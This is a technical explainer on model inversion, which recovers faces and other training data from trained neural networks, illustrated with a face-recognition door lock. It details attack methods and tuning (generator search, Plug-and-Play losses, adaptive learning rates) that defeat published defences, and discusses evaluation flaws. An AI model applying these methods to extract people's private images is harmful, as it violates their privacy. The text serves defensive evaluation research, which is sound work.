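# Assessing a Neural Network's Resilience to Model Inversion Without Testing Every Attack

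## What model inversion recovers and what resilience means

Model inversion is the use of access to a trained machine-learning model to recover information about its training data or about an input it has processed. The models are mostly neural networks, which are functions with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. A training procedure tunes the parameters until the network gives the right answers on a set of examples. Even if the finished network is distributed without those examples, its parameters depend on them, so an attacker who studies the parameters, or only observes the network's outputs, can sometimes recover a recognisable face or a patient's genes.

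Suppose a door lock contains a camera and a face-recognition network, which the manufacturer trained on photographs of the forty people allowed into a building. For each new image, the network computes a score for each person, and the lock opens if any score is high enough. The photographs never leave the manufacturer's office. Someone who removes the lock gets only the network, but might still learn a good deal from it about the forty faces.

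### Three things an attacker may want

In identity recovery, the attacker has the network, or can at least run images through it, and picks one of its classes, say employee 17. The attacker then tries to produce a picture that people would recognise as employee 17. The picture need not match any training photograph, because a good likeness is enough to cause harm. Yang, Chang and Liang (2019), in *Adversarial Neural Network Inversion via Auxiliary Knowledge Alignment*, call this "training class inference".

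In input reconstruction, the attacker has the network's output for one particular image, or the intermediate numbers (features) computed on the way to that output, and tries to recover the image. If the lock logs its forty scores each time someone approaches, a thief with the log might try to rebuild the picture of last night's visitor, who may never have been in the training set. Yang and colleagues trained a second network to reconstruct faces from a face classifier's scores. The second network learned from generic face images that anyone can collect online, and it still produced usable faces when the attacker saw only the largest fifth of the scores.

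Record reconstruction starts from the trained parameters and tries to recover one exact training example, such as the photograph of employee 17 that the manufacturer used. In *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022) gave their attacker the training algorithm and every training record except one, and asked for the missing record. The attacker recovered close copies of the missing pictures from small image classifiers, one of which had 55,000 parameters. They concede that such an attacker is unrealistic, but they chose it because a model that withstands an attacker this well informed will also withstand anyone who knows less.

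A defence or a measurement that works for one of these goals often fails for another. Differential privacy, a way of training that adds noise so that no single record can change the resulting model much, is a good example. On a dataset of handwritten digits, Balle and colleagues found that even weak settings of it stopped record reconstruction. On the same dataset, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *The Secret Revealer*, found that a very strict setting did little against an attack on what a whole class looks like. The two results are compatible. The noise hides the individual record and leaves in place whatever the records of a class have in common. (For a lock that learned each face from a single photograph, the two goals would presumably lie much closer together.)

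Membership inference is a different attack that determines only whether a given record was in the training set. It does not recover any part of a record the attacker doesn't already have. Papers abbreviate both membership inference and model inversion to "MIA", so it helps to check which one an author means.

### From drug doses to faces

The term "model inversion" dates from *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues, 2014), which studied a model that predicts a patient's stable dose of the blood thinner warfarin. The model was a linear regression on age, height, weight, other medicines and the variants of two genes. The attacker knows a patient's dose and background and tries to infer the gene variants. To do this, they list every combination of the unknown attributes, run each through the model, and weight it by how well its predicted dose fits the real one and how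 common its attributes are in the population. They then guess the gene variant with the most total weight. This guess was right up to 58% of the time, compared with 36% for guessing without the model, and its accuracy was within about five percentage points of that of a regression built specifically to predict the gene. The attack did somewhat better on patients in the training set than on others, which suggests that the model retained information specific to those patients.

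The warfarin attack recovers one missing field in a person's record. A year later, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart extended recovery to faces. In their abstract, reproduced in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, they report recovering recognisable images of people's faces using only a name and access to the model. Their method adjusted an image's pixels step by step to raise the network's confidence that the image showed the target.

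The 2015 method worked on shallow networks but failed on deep ones. When Zhang and colleagues ran it against three deep face classifiers, none of its reconstructions passed as the right person. The images were meaningless patterns, yet the classifier under attack assigned them all to the intended identity.

Zhang and colleagues (2020) narrowed the search by first training an image generator on public photographs of people outside the private training set. They then searched the faces this generator could produce for the one that the target network scored highest. Against the strongest of the three classifiers, which could identify 1,000 people, 46% of the reconstructions passed as the target person. A control that used the generator without guidance from the network scored zero, so the identities must have come from the network. *Privacy Leakage on DNNs* (Fang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024),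 a survey of more than 130 papers on attacks and defences, describes many later image attacks that build on this work.

### Access, prior knowledge and the scoring of attacks

How much an attacker can do depends on what part of the model is in view. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Inversion Attacks*, another survey, sort attacks by the interface that the model exposes. With white-box access the attacker has the parameters, and can therefore compute gradients, which give the direction in which to change each pixel so as to raise a chosen score. For the lock, this means reading the memory chip. With black-box access the attacker sees only the confidence scores, perhaps through a diagnostic port. With label-only access there is just the predicted class, as when the lock greets a visitor by name. (Usage varies: Fang and colleagues count scores and bare labels alike as black-box.)

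White-box access includes the other two, because anyone who holds the parameters can compute the scores and the labels. Hiding the parameters does not necessarily help much, however. When Balle and colleagues repeated their record reconstruction using only the network's raw outputs on a set of images instead of its parameters, the reconstructions were only marginally worse.

The attacker also has a prior, which is whatever they know about the data before seeing the model. In the warfarin study, the prior was how common each attribute is among patients. In most attacks since *The Secret Revealer*, it comes from an image generator that has learned what faces generally look like. A usable prior can require little data. When Zhang and colleagues cut the number of people in their public photographs from 1,000 to 100, the attack's success rate fell by at most seven percentage points. Using photographs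 from a different collection lowered it by more than twenty points, but straightening and cropping the faces recovered much of that loss.

An evaluator then decides whether a reconstruction shows the right person. The evaluator is usually a separate network that can recognise the same people, but sometimes it is a human judge. Attack accuracy is the share of reconstructions that the evaluator assigns to the targeted class. With 1,000 people in the training set, blind guessing would score 0.1%. The evaluator has to differ from the network under attack, or the meaningless patterns of the 2015 method would count as perfect successes. It can still make mistakes, which change the score. Attack accuracy measures identity recovery. In the other two cases, researchers can measure how far the reconstruction is from an original, for example as the average squared difference between pixels.

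### Leakage in bits

Some methods count leakage in bits, using three quantities from information theory. Entropy is the uncertainty about a quantity X before any observation:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

If four members of a household are equally likely to be at the door, H(X) = 4 × ¼ × 2 = 2 bits.

Conditional entropy is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, after someone has seen a related quantity Y:

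H(X|Y) = Σ p(y) H(X|Y = y)

If the lock's log shows only "adult" or "child", and the household has two of each, H(X|Y) = 1 bit.

Mutual information is the amount by which seeing Y reduces the uncertainty:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

For the same household and log, I(X;Y) = 2 − 1 = 1 bit.

Mutual information is an average, so it can be low even when one person has no privacy. Suppose that someone entering an office building is equally likely to be any of 1,024 people, and that the log flags one particular person whenever they come in and is otherwise blank. The entropy is 10 bits and the mutual information is about 0.011 bits, which looks like almost perfect privacy, even though the log identifies the flagged person every time they enter.

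### Resilience as a maximum over all attacks

Wu, Fredrikson and colleagues, in *A Methodology for Formalizing Model-Inversion Attacks*, began the formal study of the subject by describing model inversion as a game, and left a definition with the rigour of cryptography to future work. A workable definition needs four things settled in advance: the attacker's access, the attacker's prior, a measure of how far a reconstruction is from the truth, and the error below which it counts as a success. Any attack R then has some probability of success S(R). The model's leakage, on those terms, is the largest success probability that any attack can reach, including attacks that nobody has yet invented:

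leakage = max S(R), taken over every possible attack R

The lower this maximum, the more resilient the model. Balle and colleagues define this property for record reconstruction, calling a training procedure (η, γ)-reconstruction robust if no attack can come within error η of the missing record with probability greater than γ. Their definition also covers the randomness of training, so it describes the training procedure more than any single trained model.

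A model's resilience depends on the attacker's access. A person standing in front of the lock may recover very little from it, while a person with its memory chip may recover a great deal. The maximum also can't fall below what the attacker could achieve without the model, which was 36% in the warfarin study. If the attacker already knows that the missing photograph is one of two, a coin toss succeeds half the time whatever the defence. Only the leakage above this baseline can fairly be attributed to the model.

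The best possible attack chooses the reconstruction that is most likely to be close enough to the truth, given all the information available to the attacker. This is practical for warfarin, where one of the genes has only three possible combinations of variants, and the procedure of Fredrikson and colleagues is optimal in this sense for the information their attacker holds. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, however, can take about 10^29,592 different values. Only a minute fraction of these look like faces, but nobody can list the ones that do or calculate their probabilities exactly, so for images the best reconstruction is well defined but cannot be computed in practice.

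The remaining evidence is indirect. The success of any attack that someone actually runs is a floor for the maximum, provided the evaluator judged it correctly. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, attacked an undefended face classifier with a standard method and reached 82% attack accuracy. After they changed the attack's objective and step size, accuracy on the same classifier rose to 97%. Both numbers are valid floors, but the first was at least fifteen points below the maximum. A low score may therefore mean that the model is private or only that the attack failed, as Smith and colleagues point out.

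A mathematical proof can set an upper bound on how well any attack, including future ones, can reconstruct training data, as long as the proof's assumptions hold. Balle and colleagues prove such bounds for models trained with differential privacy. The assumptions usually concern the noise in training and the attacker's prior knowledge. If a real attacker knows more than was assumed, the bound no longer applies. The bound may also be much higher than the success rate attacks can actually achieve. For example, a proof that no attack succeeds more than 90% of the time is compatible with a model that leaks almost nothing.

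A proxy is a property that researchers can measure without inverting the model and that has correlated with leakage in the models examined so far. One example is how well the network resists small malicious changes to its input. A proxy does not set a lower or upper limit on leakage, but it may take much less work than an attack and be much more informative than a loose bound. However, researchers establish a proxy by comparing it with the results of attacks, so weak attacks can distort the comparison, and a new model may not resemble the models they tested.

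Resilience to model inversion matters more for an embedded model than for most others. A company that runs face recognition on its own servers can keep the parameters private, limit how often anyone queries the model, and replace it overnight. Strangers can reach the lock on its door, and anyone can buy another one to take apart. Balle and colleagues consider it naive to assume that a motivated attacker will never get white-box access to a model shipped in hardware. A recall is slow and doesn't protect parameters that someone has already copied. Attacks also improve while a lock is in use. The 2015 method failed completely against deep face classifiers, but the generative method of 2019 had success rates of 28% to 46% against them, and a lock can easily stay in use for longer than the four years between the two.

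## How attack tests work and why surviving them proves little

Researchers usually test a face-recognition network by running an attack on it, such as the one by Zhang and colleagues, and reporting the attack accuracy. The attack searches through the faces a generator can produce. This search has many adjustable parts, and the accuracy can depend on them as much as on the network.

### Searching a generator for one person

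An image generator is a network G that turns a short list of numbers z, called a latent vector, into an image G(z). The set of all possible latent vectors is the generator's latent space. In a generator trained on faces, most latent vectors give a plausible face, and a small change to the vector changes the face slightly. An attacker who wants to reconstruct employee 17's face from the door lock's network starts with a random latent vector, generates a face from it, and runs that face through the lock's network to get the probability it assigns to employee 17. The attacker then uses the gradient to adjust each number in the vector to raise that probability, generates a new face and repeats.

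Zhang and colleagues wrote this search as the minimisation of two penalties:

z* = argmin over z of [ L_prior(z) + λ · L_id(z) ]

L_id(z) = −log p_c(G(z))

L_prior(z) = −D(G(z))

The identity loss, L_id, is small when the target network gives the generated face a high probability p_c of belonging to class c. It is about 4.6 at a probability of 1% and about 0.01 at 99%. The prior loss, L_prior, is small when the face looks real. The discriminator, D, is a network that learned to tell photographs from generated images during the generator's training, and it gives realistic images higher scores. The weight λ, which Zhang and colleagues set to 100, balances the two losses. They ran 1,500 steps from each of five random starting vectors and kept the result with the lowest identity loss.

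Searching over latent vectors instead of pixels also cleans up the gradient. Peng, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, examined the gradient of the identity loss with respect to the pixels and found it surprisingly noisy. By the chain rule, the gradient that the attack follows is

∇_z L = Jᵀ ∇_x L

where each column of the matrix J is the change in the image that results from changing one number in z. Multiplying by Jᵀ discards every part of the pixel gradient that does not correspond to a change the generator can make. In ordinarily trained networks, the part that survived was only slightly larger than what a random direction would have left.

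The attack therefore works from a faint signal, and handling that signal better can make the attack more accurate. Peng and colleagues replaced the gradient at each step with the average gradient over 50 randomly cropped, flipped and rotated copies of the image. Against one face classifier, attack accuracy rose from 71% to 84%, although the classifier had not changed.

### The Plug-and-Play Attack

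The usual test for defences on high-resolution faces is the attack from *Plug & Play Attacks* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2022). It uses StyleGAN2, a pretrained generator that anyone can download, and the same copy works against any face-recognition network. The attacker draws 2,000 latent vectors and keeps the 200 whose faces the target network scores highest for the chosen person. The attack then adjusts these vectors step by step, randomly cropping and resizing each face before computing the gradient. This gives little advantage to images that fool the network only at one exact framing. Finally, the attack scores each face under 100 more random crops and keeps the 50 with the best averages. This takes about five minutes per person on one graphics processor.

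Struppek and colleagues also replaced the identity loss. The formula above, −log p_c, is the standard cross-entropy loss. Its gradient with respect to the network's raw score for the target class is p_c − 1, which shrinks to nothing as the probability approaches 1. The network often becomes confident early in the search, and the face then stops changing while it still resembles its random starting point. The Plug-and-Play Attack uses the Poincaré distance, a measure of distance in a curved space:

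d(u, v) = arcosh( 1 + 2‖u − v‖² / [(1 − ‖u‖²)(1 − ‖v‖²)] )

Here u is the list of raw scores divided by the sum of their absolute values, and v is the ideal answer, with 0.9999 for the target and 0 for everyone else. Since v has a length close to 1, the last bracket is close to zero, and the distance stays steep even when the network's confidence in the target is almost total. The attack has no prior loss because a discriminator would keep the generated faces close to the public photographs used to train the generator.

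Each of these choices affects the score. Against one network trained on FaceScrub, a collection of photographs of 530 celebrities, the full attack had an attack accuracy of 94%. Accuracy was 76% with cross-entropy in place of the Poincaré loss, 79% with a discriminator added, 80% without the final selection, and 58% with a different kind of generator. Struppek and colleagues also ran four published attacks against a single smaller network trained on the same celebrities. The attack of Zhang and colleagues scored 13%, two attacks from 2021 scored 6% and 62%, and the Plug-and-Play Attack scored 88%. Someone who tried only the first two would have thought the network was fairly private.

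### What each level of access requires

All the attacks described so far compute gradients through the target network, so they need white-box access. They also need a generator for the right kind of image, or enough public images to train one.

An attacker who sees only confidence scores can't compute gradients but can still rank candidate faces. Zhou and colleagues describe three ways of using the ranking. MIRROR runs a genetic algorithm, which keeps the latent vectors that score well and recombines and mutates them. RLBMI trains a reinforcement-learning agent to move through the latent space, with the scores as its reward. SMILE first trains a stand-in for the target network and uses it to find good starting points, so it needs fewer queries to the target itself. All three work less well if the network's owner truncates or perturbs the scores, or limits how often anyone can query the network.

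Label-only attacks have even less information, because the model returns only its predicted label. BREP-MI tests points on a small sphere around the current latent vector. If every point still produces the target person's label, it enlarges the sphere. Otherwise, it moves away from the points where the label changed. This takes many queries for each person. LOKT uses its queries to label synthetic images, trains a stand-in network on those labels, and then runs an ordinary white-box attack on the stand-in. Its success depends on how closely the stand-in imitates the target model.

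Yang and colleagues train an inverse network that turns a list of scores back into a picture. The attacker must run many generic images through the target model to train this network, but can then reconstruct each new picture in a single pass.

An attacker with white-box access can also run the attacks designed for the other two access levels, and these may succeed where a white-box attack fails. A defence that spoils the gradients may stop the Plug-and-Play Attack but do nothing against a genetic search, which never computes a gradient. Quantizing a network can have the same effect, even when it isn't meant as a defence, because rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere. In *On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks* (2026), this blocked the gradients of a white-box attack on palmprint classifiers. An owner who expects attackers to obtain the parameters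 would therefore also have to run the attacks that need less access.

### Counting the possible tests

Zhou and colleagues list 19 representative attacks on image classifiers and face-recognition models. Suppose the owner of the lock wanted to run each of them with five generators, four losses and five step sizes against each of the 40 employees:

19 × 5 × 4 × 5 × 40 = 76,000 runs

At five minutes a run, one graphics processor would need about 264 days, or 18 years for a network that recognises 1,000 people. These figures are rough. They include some combinations that are impossible, because not every attack accepts every loss, but they leave out many settings, such as the number of steps and the cropping method. Five minutes is also too low for some methods. One of the 2021 attacks that Struppek and colleagues timed needed between 35 minutes and two hours of preparation for each person.

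More computing power would not make the test exhaustive. The step size can be any positive number, so any finite grid of values leaves gaps. Settings also interact, so trying each one separately can miss a combination that works. An owner can also run only attacks that already exist. Someone who tested the smaller FaceScrub network in 2020 with the attack of Zhang and colleagues would have reported 13%, while someone who tested the same network with an attack available two years later would have reported 88%.

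### Changing the loss and the step size

Smith and colleagues measured how much a standard test can miss. They tested networks trained in 13 ways: nine with published privacy methods, three with common training techniques, and one with no defence. They used two network architectures, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-169, and two collections of faces, FaceScrub and the 1,000 celebrities with the most images in CelebA. They ran three variants of the Plug-and-Play Attack against each network, for a total of 156 conditions (13 × 2 × 2 × 3). Each attack targeted 100 people.

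One variant was the attack as published, with the Poincaré loss and a learning rate (the setting that governs step size) of 0.005. The other two used a learning rate of 0.05 and a different loss. Everything else about the search stayed essentially the same, including the generator. One formula covers both of the new losses:

L_α = −Σ q_j log p_j, where q_c = 1 − α + α/C for the target and q_j = α/C for everyone else

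C is the number of people the network can recognize. Setting α = 0 gives ordinary cross-entropy, the loss that Struppek and colleagues had abandoned. Setting α = −0.05 gives negative label smoothing, in which the target's weight is slightly above 1 and the other weights are slightly below 0. The gradient with respect to the target's raw score is p_c − q_c. For a network that recognizes 530 people and already assigns the target a probability of 99.9%, this is −0.001 with cross-entropy and about −0.051 with negative smoothing, so the search still has a gradient about fifty times larger at the point where cross-entropy stalls.

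The table gives the attack accuracy Smith and colleagues measured on the ResNet-152 networks, first for the published attack and then for the most successful of the three variants.

| Training | What it changes | FaceScrub | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | Nothing | 82.3% → 96.9% | 45.9% → 69.5% |
| MID (Mutual Information Defense) | Penalises an estimate of the mutual information between the training images and the network's internal features | 39.1% → 59.0% | 47.4% → 78.1% |
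| BiDO (Bilateral Dependency Optimization) | Weakens the dependence of the features on the image and strengthens the dependence between features and output | 75.4% → 87.6% | 36.2% → 52.1% |
| TL-DMI (transfer learning) | Starts from a publicly trained network and trains only the deeper layers on private images | 15.1% → 45.9% | 28.1% → 51.3% |
| NegLS (negative label smoothing) | Makes the network overconfident | 10.5% → 69.2% | 34.0% → 35.9% |
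| RoLSS | Removes the last stage's skip connection, a shortcut around some layers | 47.4% → 63.1% | 4.6% → 7.2% |
| RoLSS-SSF | Weakens that connection but keeps it | 34.3% → 49.2% | 3.9% → 4.5% |
| Trap-MID | Plants a trigger pattern for each person, which the network then accepts as that person | 40.1% → 87.3% | 9.2% → 30.2% |
| MIDRE | Erases random patches of the training images | 45.6% → 70.4% | 16.7% → 25.8% |
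| AT-AT (anti-adversarial training) | Makes the network easier to fool with tiny changes to its input | 5.8% → 5.8% | 4.9% → 5.5% |
| MixUp | Blends pairs of training images and their labels | 48.8% → 90.6% | 25.6% → 66.8% |
| Adversarial training, weaker | Trains on images altered slightly to fool the network | 67.6% → 84.2% | 41.5% → 56.9% |
| Adversarial training, stronger | Does the same with larger alterations | 43.0% → 63.2% | 26.6% → 36.4% |

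Leakage rose on 25 of the 26 network-dataset pairs, all except AT-AT on FaceScrub. Its inventors built AT-AT to study what makes networks leak, and Smith and colleagues do not count it as a practical defence. Under the adapted attack, Trap-MID leaked more than the undefended network had under the published attack.

The ranking of the defences changed too. On FaceScrub, NegLS had the second-lowest leakage of the 13 conditions under the published attack. Under the strongest variant it fell to seventh, behind MID, TL-DMI and both versions of RoLSS. A manufacturer who relied on the published attack could have chosen NegLS over TL-DMI and ended up with the leakier network. The DenseNet-169 results were similar, with NegLS's leakage on FaceScrub rising from 20.8% to 83.9%.

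According to Smith and colleagues, the NegLS paper tested its defence against other losses, other learning rates and other ways of choosing the starting vectors. It did not test cross-entropy combined with a higher learning rate. That combination raised attack accuracy on the FaceScrub network from 10.5% to 46.7%, and negative smoothing with the higher rate raised it to 69.2%.

Neither new variant was the best attack on every pair. Negative smoothing beat the published attack on 25 of the 26 pairs, but cross-entropy did worse than the published attack on seven, including both BiDO networks. Against MID and MixUp on FaceScrub, though, cross-entropy was the best of the three. Both new variants changed the loss and the learning rate together, so the experiment does not show how much each change contributed. On CelebA, the two RoLSS networks identified only 54% and 43% of ordinary test photographs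 correctly, so they had probably learned less about each face, which would explain their low figures.

The same changes did much less for a second attack, IF-GMI, which adjusts the generator's internal features as well as the latent vector. On the 13 FaceScrub networks with the ResNet-152 architecture, they raised its attack accuracy for only three and lowered it for the rest. One of the three was NegLS, where accuracy rose from 8.7% to 53.2%. Before the changes, two respected attacks had both achieved low accuracy against NegLS, which wrongly suggested that it leaked very little. The two attacks share a generator and both follow gradients through the target network, so they can fail for the same reason, which makes low accuracy from both weaker evidence of resilience than it seems.

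### Failing to find what is there

A network can defeat an attack without losing any information. For example, the lock's network could multiply all its raw scores by 1,000 before converting them to probabilities. Each image's most likely person would stay the same, so the lock would work exactly as before, but the probabilities would almost always be very close to 0 or 1. An attack that uses cross-entropy would then stall at the first face that the network places narrowly in employee 17's class, which may look little like employee 17. An attacker with the parameters could undo this defence by dividing the scores by 1,000. The Plug-and-Play Attack doesn't need that step, because its Poincaré loss already divides the scores by their total size.

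Several real defences also interfere with the search, though more subtly. *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy* (Torp, Smith and Breuer, 2026) distinguishes defences that aim to reduce the private information in a network (MID, BiDO and TL-DMI) from defences that suppress the gradients an attack uses (NegLS, both versions of RoLSS, and Trap-MID). NegLS disrupts the confidence scores that guide the search. With Trap-MID, a picture that contains the trigger pattern earns a high score, which gives the search an easier goal than a face. In both cases the network may still hold the information an attacker needs, and an attack with a different loss or a larger step may recover it.

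There is visible evidence of this for NegLS. When Smith and colleagues plotted the FaceScrub network's gradients during the published attack, the plots showed eyes, a nose and a mouth, although the attack succeeded only 10.5% of the time. However, the lack of a clear face in the gradients doesn't reliably indicate that a network is resilient. Trap-MID's gradients were sparse and looked much less like a face, but the adapted attack succeeded against its network 87.3% of the time.

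Suppressed gradients don't explain everything, because the published settings were also not the best ones. Leakage from TL-DMI, which aims to reduce information, tripled on FaceScrub, and the undefended network leaked more as well.

Smith and colleagues compare this with earlier research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network err. Defences against adversarial examples repeatedly seemed to work because the attacks used to test them could not optimise against the defended network. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner called this problem "obfuscated gradients" in 2018, and Tramèr and colleagues returned to it in 2020. Researchers in that field came to expect adaptive attacks, in which the tester changes the attack's objective or settings to suit each defence. Model inversion researchers have used such tests inconsistently. The Trap-MID paper tested attackers who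 knew about the triggers, and the MIDRE paper tested attackers who knew about the erased patches, but many papers ran the Plug-and-Play Attack with its published settings.

A failed search may also be harder to notice in model inversion than in an attack with adversarial examples, where the attacker sees immediately whether the network has made a mistake. Struppek and colleagues produced three very different faces that a network assigned to the same person with probabilities close to 1, though none had that person's features. Without a picture of the target, an attacker could not have told these failures from successes. A tester who has the training photographs can see that the faces are wrong but can't see why they are wrong.

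### The case for testing

Attack tests are still worth running because a successful attack is direct evidence of leakage. If an attack produces a recognisable picture of employee 17 that the generator could not have produced without information from the network, the network leaks, regardless of how it was trained or what other attackers might know. A test with a 97% attack success rate is also close to the worst case, since no future attack can exceed it by more than three percentage points.

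A few adaptive runs can reveal much of what a fixed attack misses. Smith and colleagues raised the measured leakage on FaceScrub by 59 points for NegLS and 47 for Trap-MID with only two more runs per network, neither of which required a new kind of attack. An undefended network of the same design is a useful control, because an attack that fails on it can't show whether a defence works. But the control is not enough by itself. The published attack scored 82% on the undefended FaceScrub network and still missed most of what NegLS leaked. Zhou and colleagues also recommend adaptive attacks, and ask researchers to report the computing time and number of queries that each attack used. Readers need those figures to judge how thorough the search was.

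A low score is hard to interpret even after such a set of attacks. Smith and colleagues ran six attacks, three variants each of the Plug-and-Play Attack and IF-GMI, on the AT-AT network trained on FaceScrub, and the best reached 7.1%. That is more than 35 times the rate expected from guessing at random among 530 people, so the network leaks something. The score may be low because the network holds little else that would help to reconstruct a face, or because all six attacks failed for the same reason, as two did on NegLS.

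## How a reconstruction is judged a success

A high score can mislead as well as a low one, because an evaluator can accept a face that looks nothing like the target.

### The standard evaluator

To score an attack on the door lock, a tester would usually train a second network, with a different architecture, on the same photographs of the forty employees. Most research on identity recovery has used this procedure since the generative attack of 2019 introduced it.

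Such evaluators recognise ordinary photographs well. The two that Smith and colleagues trained identified 96.9% of unseen FaceScrub photographs and 91.2% of unseen CelebA photographs. They may be less reliable on reconstructions, because a reconstruction comes from a long search for images that a very similar network scores highly, and the evaluator may make the same mistakes as that network.

Some testers avoid part of this problem by training the evaluator on different data. *An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline* (2025) describes an evaluator that learns the same classes from public images the target network has not seen. This requires public images of every class, which are easy to find for celebrities or dog breeds but probably not for forty employees.

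### Measures of similarity

Researchers often report other measures besides attack accuracy, such as feature distance. Struppek and colleagues ran each reconstruction and the target's training photographs through a network, compared the numbers in the layer just before the scores, and recorded the squared distance to the nearest photograph. They did this with both the evaluator and FaceNet, a public face-recognition network. FaceNet did not learn the private classification task, so it is less likely to share the target network's mistakes. The FaceNet baseline for real FaceScrub photographs was 0.63. Reconstructions from the Plug-and-Play Attack averaged 0.74 and those from the 2019 attack 1.26. The first set was clearly closer, but no particular distance marks the point at which a face becomes recognisable, so we can't work out from these averages how many of the faces a colleague would recognise.

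The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares two whole collections of images, using the mean μ and covariance Σ of their features:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

FID measures whether the reconstructions as a group resemble the training photographs as a group. Shuffling the forty employees' reconstructions so that every face had the wrong name would not change the FID for the whole set. A lower FID is better, but it can fall even when an attack becomes less accurate. Adding a discriminator to the Plug-and-Play Attack reduced its accuracy but also lowered its FID slightly, from 46.3 to 45.6.

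For input reconstruction, testers often put the mean squared error between pixels (MSE) on a logarithmic scale, as the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR):

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(MAX² / MSE)

where MAX is the largest value a pixel can take. Two further measures are less literal. SSIM compares brightness, contrast and structure in small windows of the two images, and LPIPS compares features that a pretrained network computes from them. A pixel measure can penalise a perfectly recognisable face for being a few pixels too far to the left, while a blurred average face may score quite well.

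Sun, Gazagnadou and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Assessment on Reconstructed Images*, compared these measures with human judgement. Their attacker recovers an image from the gradients that a network computed on it, a close relative of input reconstruction. They attacked 14 networks on each of five datasets and asked five people about each result. For faces, the annotators saw an original and a reconstruction and judged whether both showed the same person. Some pairs were deliberate mismatches, to discourage automatic yeses. Sun and colleagues then ranked the networks by how often people recognised the reconstructions, and compared this ranking with the one each measure gave, using Kendall's τ:

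τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

Fourteen networks make 91 pairs. On CelebA, PSNR had a τ of 0.56, so it put about 71 of the 91 pairs in the same order as people did. FID had a τ of 0.10, or about 50 pairs, which is hardly better than chance. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures of everyday objects and animals, FID was the best of the existing measures and SSIM the worst, so none of them is a safe choice for every dataset.

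Sun and colleagues also trained a replacement metric, SemSim, on the human answers. It learns features in which an original lies closer to its recognisable reconstructions than to its unrecognisable ones. When trained only on the other four datasets, it ordered about 77 of the 91 pairs on CelebA as people did. Using a classifier as the evaluator also worked well. On CIFAR-100, a classifier with 82% test accuracy reached a τ of 0.70, while one with 65% reached 0.50. However, the attack in this study tried to match gradients. Identity recovery tries to raise the score of a chosen class, so a high classifier score is much less informative there.

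### False successes and Type I adversarial examples

The adversarial examples in the previous section were inputs with a small change that makes a network err. Tang, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attack Type I*, call these Type II and describe an opposite kind, in which the input changes a great deal but the network's answer stays the same. If f is the network and "oracle" is an ideal judge, in practice a person, then x′ is a Type I adversarial example for the original x when

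f(x′) = f(x) and oracle(x′) ≠ oracle(x)

These examples exist because a network can ignore features that matter. Tang and colleagues trained a network to distinguish points on an inner sphere from points on an outer one in 100 dimensions. The network could use only 90 directions, yet it misclassified fewer than one in 10,000 test points. They could move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one along the ten ignored directions without changing the network's output.

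A face-recognition network that controls a lock might tell forty employees apart by their eyebrows and jaws and ignore their noses. A face with employee 17's eyebrows and jaw but a stranger's nose would get a very high score for employee 17. A second network trained on the same forty people might well ignore noses too.

Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, point out that a false success in model inversion fits the same definition. Let T be the target network, x a real photograph of person c, and r a reconstruction that does not look like that person:

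T(r) = T(x) = c and oracle(r) ≠ oracle(x)

The match is exact but proves little by itself, because without a limit on how far x′ may be from x, any image that a network wrongly assigns to a class satisfies the definition, including an ordinary photograph of a stranger. The substantial claim is that these errors transfer, so the evaluator makes them too.

Ho and colleagues tested how often evaluators accept failed reconstructions. They ran the Plug-and-Play Attack on a ResNet-18 network trained on FaceScrub and collected the reconstructions that did not show the right person. As a control, they took the same number of ordinary photographs of people outside FaceScrub and gave each a random FaceScrub name. The standard evaluator accepted 89.04% of the failed reconstructions as the named person, but only 0.94% of the photographs. MaxViT, an evaluator with a different architecture, accepted 73.95%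 of the reconstructions and 0.22% of the photographs.

The evaluator's errors clearly follow those of the target network, but it is less clear what the failed reconstructions contain. The photographs had random names, so they had no particular reason to resemble the named person, whereas the attack selected every reconstruction because the target network scored it as similar to that person. Some of that similarity may be real, such as the right eyebrows on the wrong face, and would then be a partial leak. A stricter control would use photographs of strangers whom the target network mistakes for the named person.

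### Re-scoring attacks with a multimodal language model

Ho and colleagues replaced the standard evaluator with a multimodal language model, which accepts images as well as text and has not been trained for the target network's task. They showed Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash a reconstruction beside four real photographs of the target and asked whether the reconstruction showed the same person. They told it to allow for differences in age, lighting, hairstyle and glasses, and to answer only yes or no. Judging 71,880 images cost about $21.

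They re-scored 27 set-ups, 23 of which had no defence. The table shows five of these. The last two columns give the share of images that the standard evaluator accepted, first among those Gemini accepted and then among those Gemini rejected. KEDMI and PLG-MI are attacks that train their generators with help from the target network.

| Attack and target network | Generator's training images | Standard evaluator | Gemini | Accepted, if Gemini accepted | Accepted, if Gemini rejected |
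|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-and-Play, ResNet-18 | Photographs | 91.39% | 28.37% | 94.58% | 90.09% |
| Plug-and-Play, MaxViT | Photographs | 79.48% | 30.19% | 84.84% | 77.16% |
| IF-GMI, ResNet-18 | Portraits in art | 72.50% | 1.56% | 90.91% | 72.21% |
| PLG-MI, VGG16 | Photographs from CelebA | 98.73% | 73.73% | 98.46% | 99.49% |
| KEDMI, VGG16 | Photographs from CelebA | 73.13% | 69.53% | 74.59% | 69.80% |

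The two evaluators differ in which images they accept, as well as how many. In most of these rows, the standard evaluator was about as likely to accept an image Gemini had rejected as one Gemini had accepted. Even for KEDMI, they often disagreed about individual images, but their totals are only 3.6 points apart because the disagreements nearly cancelled out.

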